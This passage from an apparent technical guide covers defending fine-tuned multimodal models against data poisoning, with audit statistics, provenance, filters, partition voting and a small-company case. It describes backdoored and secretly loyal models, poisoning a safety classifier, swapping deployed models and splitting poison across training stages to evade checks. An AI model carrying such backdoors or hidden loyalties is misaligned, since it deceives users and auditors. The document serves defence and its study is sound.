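Confidentiality is a serious obstacle here, as it is for fine-tuning services. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests secure computing environments, or splitting the work so that each auditor sees only part of the company's operations. Splitting the work between a data auditor and a model auditor would be a mistake unless they could exchange suspected triggers. It may be better to run the auditor's software on the developer's computers and release only the findings. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor reads samples through a software tool, so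 a developer could probably use it this way.

Auditors also need enough independence to choose which samples to inspect and to follow unexpected leads. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between using a few evaluators who have extensive access inside companies and using more outside auditors who have less access but more independence. A developer could reasonably remove patients' details from a published report, but the auditor should be free to say whether the removed material affects the conclusion.

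None of this helps if the developer shows the auditor the wrong data. The auditor can check the dataset against signed training records if the developer recorded the dataset's hash when training began. The records must also cover every stage of fine-tuning, because an auditor who sees two of three datasets could miss all the poison. Regulators may be able to demand access to the data and records, but a buyer will usually need to secure it in the contract.

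### How much a clean audit is worth

A clean audit should reduce suspicion only as far as the auditor's detection rate justifies. If p is the probability of a backdoor before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. At the detection rates Egler and colleagues report for a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean audit based only on questioning the model lowers this to 9.8%. A clean audit lowers it to 6.2% if the auditors read the training data, and to 4.5% if they use all the tools. The rates for a multimodal model could be quite different, but a clean result from an audit that would rarely find a backdoor provides little reassurance for any model.

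The best way to make a clean result more convincing is to measure the auditors' detection rate on the same model. A third party could make copies of the model, plant known backdoors in some of them, and have the auditors examine all the copies without knowing which ones were altered. If they find ten out of ten planted backdoors, the detection rate for backdoors of that kind is at least 74%, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). Finding twenty out of twenty would raise the lower bound to 86%.

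An attacker may have used a different kind of backdoor from the planted ones, though. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when language models lie. With full access and the most data, the detectors' average AUC was 0.99 for the kind of lie in the training examples but only 0.67 for new kinds. The planted backdoors should therefore include types that the auditors haven't prepared for.

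Repeated audits can help too. Egler and colleagues had an additional AI auditor review the reports from ten separate audits and investigate further where needed. This approach, using only the training data and questions, caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, so a buyer who can afford two audits should probably choose auditors who use different methods.

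The audit report should state what access the auditors had, which triggers they tested and how many planted backdoors they found. It should also give the model's hash, because the findings don't cover versions that the developer fine-tunes later.

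## Combining data controls with model-side defences

A developer can record and filter training data, change how the model learns from it, audit the finished model and check inputs after deployment. Some of these measures strengthen others, but some fail against the same attacks. Two proposals from 2026 describe how a company could combine them. Both mainly concern language models at the largest AI companies, but much of their advice also applies to fine-tuning a multimodal model.

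### What the two proposals ask for

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is a research note about attackers who poison a very capable model so that it secretly serves them. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee or another AI system. Forethought describes three levels of company security.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
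|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model or its standing instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Track all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

Plan A differs from plan B only in having tamper-proof tracking, so a company knows exactly what the model learned from and can filter all of that data and keep it for auditors. Under plan B, an insider could add poisoned samples after the filter had run, and the auditors would examine a dataset that looked complete but wasn't. Forethought expects plan B to be inadequate and would accept it only while a company builds a tracking system.

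Under plan C, an attacker can train a malicious model separately and swap it for the approved one, without having to poison any data. Even careful data records offer little protection against this unless someone also checks which model is running.

Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident in the note's methods and conclusions. The author suspects that leading companies are now at plan C, but thinks they will more likely than not reach plan A before data poisoning can cause a catastrophe. The note suggests giving about 55% of additional research effort to plan B, 40% to plan A and 5% to plan C. These figures are one person's judgement rather than experimental results.

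Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommend four kinds of defence:

- Infrastructure security limits who can change datasets, filters and weights, and requires more than one person to approve a change.
- Data auditing covers filters and provenance records.
- Model auditing should happen at every saved version during training, not only at the end.
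- AI control means monitoring and restricting the model in use, on the assumption that it may be compromised.

Forethought relies mainly on complete data records, whereas Banerjee and Aarne doubt that a developer can ever be certain a model is clean. They consider all four kinds of defence underdeveloped and want the US government to fund research, stage mock attacks on companies, write voluntary security standards and set up a centre for sharing threat information.

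Recording every update to the weights, with the data behind it, would probably require too much storage in the largest training runs. Fine-tuning runs are much smaller, so a developer who trains three times on 20,000 samples can record the order in which the samples were used in a file with 60,000 entries.

### Doubts about the threat

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Kwon and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritise secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a particular person, company or government without its users or auditors knowing. Hidden loyalties escape the public scrutiny and market pressure that may restrain disclosed ones. Kwon and colleagues consider the problem tractable because defenders can test how a model treats specific people and governments, whereas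 accidental misalignment has no particular beneficiary to test for.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* claims more than its evidence supports. It cites an experiment with open text models, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), and the case of xAI's Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI called this behaviour unintended, as the paper's own summary notes. The Grok case shows that a deployed model can favour one person's views without disclosing it, but not that anyone planted a loyalty.

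A sceptic could also cite both proposals to argue that a firm fine-tuning a model to read invoices has little reason to spend money on defending against secret loyalties. Forethought believes these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't yet scheme on an attacker's behalf.

Ordinary backdoors are a better reason for such a firm to act, and the same records, filters and approvals protect against them. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher whose text in public code repositories ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and let users bypass the model's safety limits. Lamerton and Roger's results also support checking the data. A monitor flagged poisoned samples, while audits that only questioned the model failed. However, a smaller share of the monitor's flags were correct when poison was rarer.

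### Finding clean reference data

Many model-side defences, including CleanSight, need a trusted clean set, and provenance records can help supply one.

In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences for small image classifiers after adding a few poisoned samples to the defences' reference sets.

| Defence | Purpose | Poisoned samples in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
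|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Find poisoned samples | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD | Identify backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

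A single poisoned sample made the Frequency Detector useless. Defences for multimodal models are newer and may tolerate more contamination, but a developer shouldn't assume so without testing them.

People can't reliably pick out clean samples. In the same study, they were good at spotting wrong labels but did little better than chance when the attacker had only altered the images slightly. Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part performs badly on the other. It produced completely clean reference sets against a wide range of attacks, but it relies on poison shifting the data measurably, and a future attack might shift it less.

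Taking a random sample from filtered data is also risky. In the earlier example based on *TraceGuard*'s average results, 80 poisoned samples remained among 89,950. A random 1,000 of those 89,950 would have a 59% chance of containing at least one poisoned sample.

A developer with good provenance records can instead choose a source that an attacker probably couldn't reach, such as photographs that its own staff took and labelled. These should resemble the images customers submit, because a defence that learned what is normal from sharp, well-lit pictures may raise false alarms on blurry ones.

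### Limits that make a filter stronger

A filter works better when the developer also limits how much each account can contribute. If an attack needs b poisoned samples in the training data and the filter has recall r, the attacker must submit about

b / (1 − r)

Suppose an attack needs 90 poisoned samples in the training data and each account can add 10. Nine accounts are enough without a filter. A filter with TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4% would raise this to 563 accounts, which together would submit about 5,600 samples.

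The benefit almost disappears if the attacker can adapt to the filter. One adapted attack in the TraceGuard tests reduced recall to 12.7%. At that recall, an attacker would need about 103 samples from 11 accounts.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for pretraining on 100 trillion tokens. Even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need only about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. They conclude that filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate. The problem is worse on the open web because nobody limits how much one attacker can publish, whereas a developer who collects fine-tuning data can set such a limit.

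Both proposals also suggest restricting who knows how the filter works, so that attackers can't practise against it. Banerjee and Aarne would split the filtering among several teams, but warn that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power among the few people who know the whole process.

### Votes from separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to guarantee that a limited number of poisoned samples won't change a classifier's answer. The developer uses a hash to assign each training sample to one of many partitions, trains a separate model on each partition and combines their predictions by vote. Adding or deleting one sample changes one partition, so it can change at most one vote.

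If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, no set of m additions or deletions can change the result as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2m + 1

The factor of two is there because a vote can switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Suppose 70 of 100 models answer "red" and 20 answer "blue". The gap is 50, so the answer is safe against 24 changes. Replacing a sample counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition.

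Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added samples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Harder tasks probably need more data per model, which leaves fewer models to vote.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each sample. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that these voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and each model learns from as little data as possible. These methods should suit fine-tuning, since a pretrained model can often learn a new task from relatively few examples.

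In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to models that write text. Because many differently worded answers can be equally acceptable, they also calculated how many samples an attacker would have to change to force a particular harmful answer.

Researchers divided 50,000 examples of requests to software tools among 500 copies of a small text model. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call the wrong tool. The fine-tuned system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Training and deploying the copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor. But running the copies one after another increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150.

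*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting also protects against backdoor triggers, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data, but Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The guarantee helps only if the operator counts the votes on the actual input, including any trigger, because a large majority on ordinary test pictures doesn't guarantee the result for the same pictures with a patterned square in the corner.

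The guarantee may underestimate the protection, because it assumes that one poisoned sample can control an entire model. In the GPT-3.5-turbo tests with 1,000 training samples, a reliable backdoor took between 20 and 90 poisoned samples. If 100 models were each trained on 1,000 samples, backdooring 51 of them would take roughly 1,000 to 4,600 poisoned samples at those rates. This is only an estimate based on text models.

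Provenance could make the guarantee more useful. If the developer assigns whole accounts to partitions, a dishonest account can affect only one vote, however many samples it adds. The answer in the earlier example would then be safe against 24 dishonest accounts instead of 24 changed samples. However, very large accounts would make the partitions uneven, and an attacker could still open many accounts.

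### Recovery after a discovery

Keeping each account's samples in one partition would also reduce the retraining needed for recovery. Suppose a developer wants to remove 120 samples from one account. If a hash had spread them across 100 partitions, the developer would have to retrain about 70 models instead of one.

A developer with a single model has to retrain all of it, but can use data records to decide what to leave out. These records are most valuable when nobody can recognise the poisoned samples. Banerjee and Aarne point to the *Phantom Transfer* study, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poison even when given an exact description of the attack. If an investigation traces the attack to one supplier, the developer can remove all of that supplier's data without identifying the poisoned samples.

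Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording which model wrote each synthetic sample. A model can acquire hidden traits from harmless-looking text written by a model built on the same base model. Developers wouldn't find these samples by searching for suspicious words, but they could identify them if they had recorded the name and version of the model that wrote each one.

### Defences that fail together

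Two defences can fail at once if they share a component. TraceGuard relies on CLIP, whose image encoder many multimodal models also use. If someone had tampered with that encoder, the filter might treat images containing the trigger as normal while the model learned to respond to them. Using a different encoder for the filter would reduce this risk, but TraceGuard caught far less poisoned data with the alternatives tested.

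Voting has a similar weakness, because its guarantee covers only the data that the developer divides among the models. All 500 copies in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment started from the same pretrained model. If that model had contained a backdoor, every copy could have inherited it, and all 500 might have voted for the attacker's answer.

An attacker can also compromise the monitor. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful content, and ordinary testing could miss the damage. If the same team trains the model and its monitor on data from the same supplier, one intrusion could affect both. Kwon and colleagues advise governments to get evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems under evaluation.

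An attacker could divide the poison between pretraining and fine-tuning so that each part looks harmless. The data could then pass careful checks at both stages because neither team would see the whole attack.

Even a successful filter can create a problem for the next defence. The 80 poisoned samples left among 89,950 give a poison rate of 0.09%. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* tested only a 5% rate, which is more than 50 times higher. The remaining poisoned samples also aren't a random selection, because they are the ones the filter classified as clean.

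At a poisoning rate of 0.09%, a backdoor with a small image trigger may not form, though one with a text trigger could. Published results for individual defences can't show what will happen when a developer uses those defences in sequence.

### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and an audit misses 40%. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that only 4% of attacks get past both. The correct calculation is

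P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(audit misses, given that the filter missed)

The second probability is 40% only if the two failures are independent. If 5% of attacks use faint whole-image patterns, which both defences always miss, and the defences fail independently on all other attacks, about 6.8% of attacks get past both. If the audit missed every attack that the filter missed, the share would be 10%.

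CleanSight, PurMM and BYE all rely on the same sign, so an attack that hides it, such as one using a faint pattern across the whole image, could get past more than one of them. A developer would probably gain more by combining one of these methods with a filter that compares samples, or with limits on data sources, than by using all three.

An attacker who can practise against copies of the filter and the audit will look for an attack that gets past both. Average failure rates don't show whether such an attack exists.

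Forethought's research plan includes an exercise in which one team plays the attacker while the defenders' methods stay fixed. The attackers get increasing help, such as the ability to add data at any stage or to test their poison against the filter repeatedly, until they succeed. The defenders then improve their methods against that attack, and the process repeats.

A developer can run a smaller version by planting known attacks in copies of its data and counting how many get past every defence. As in a model audit, if the defences stopped 20 out of 20 planted attacks, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To show that the rate is below 4%, they would have to stop 74 out of 74.

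### One project from intake to recall

Suppose a ten-person company makes an app that answers growers' questions about photographs of their crops. It fine-tunes an open multimodal model on 20,000 samples, of which 12,000 come from a public dataset, 6,000 from a labelling supplier and 2,000 from its own agronomists. Banerjee and Aarne wrote their recommendations for the most advanced AI systems and don't want to impose the same requirements on smaller ones. The company can still adopt cheaper versions of several recommendations.

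| Stage | Main checks | Who decides | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Record and hash every sample, and store another 500 samples from the agronomists separately as a trusted clean set | Data lead | A missing source or a hash that doesn't match |
| Filtering | Run the filter on the data, and on a copy with 50 planted samples | Data lead | More than five planted samples get through, or one source has an unexplained cluster of flags |
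| Training | Use only the recorded data and an official copy of the starting model | Engineer | Any file that doesn't match the record |
| Audit | Add suspicious patterns from flagged samples to clean pictures and compare the answers | An agronomist who didn't train the model | A pattern that repeatedly changes the answer |
| Release | Confirm that the deployed model is the one the auditor tested | Two people, including one who didn't build it | An unresolved finding or an objection from either person |

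Banerjee and Aarne call the planted samples canary tests. If a filter that used to catch them suddenly misses them, someone may have tampered with it. The company plants them in a copy so that they never reach the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging who approved a release, what tests they relied on and how the model should behave. In a company this small, the independent approver could be the head of customer support or an outside consultant. The approver needs the authority to delay a launch but doesn't need to understand the model's weights.

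Most of this is affordable. A filter with a 5.4% false-positive rate would flag about 1,080 clean samples. At one minute each, an agronomist would need 18 hours to check them, which would cost $1,080 at $60 an hour. Twenty test runs with planted attacks would cost $900 if each takes 15 hours on a processor rented at $3 an hour. Setting up the records might take an engineer a week.

The company probably can't afford a 100-model vote, which would multiply the computation for every question by about 100. A cheaper option adapts Banerjee and Aarne's suggestion that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. The app could send 1% of its questions to another developer's model and have an agronomist review the disagreements. If an attacker used a trigger ten times a month, that month's sample would have only about a 10% chance of including a triggered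 question. The company should therefore check every answer in the riskiest category, such as pesticide doses.

If money is very tight, the company should keep the records and an earlier model before paying for anything else. It can run a better filter on stored data next year, but it can't reconstruct a lost source or recover a model it has deleted.

Three months after release, the labelling supplier reports that an intruder could edit its files for a week in March. The company's records show that 1,400 of its training samples arrived during or after that week, but nobody knows whether any are poisoned.

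Any employee on duty should be able to withdraw the model at once, but restoring it should require both release approvers. The company returns to a version it trained in February. If this had been its first release, the company would have to use the original open model or switch the feature off. It tells customers which dates are affected so that growers can recheck important advice, and it keeps the 1,400 samples isolated for investigators.

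If the filter and the audit find nothing, the approvers then have to decide whether to use those samples again. Leaving them out is usually better, because a clean result from either check is weak evidence that the samples are safe. They make up only 7% of the data, and a new training run costs $45. If the new model does worse on a particular crop, the company can ask its own agronomists to label more photographs of that crop.
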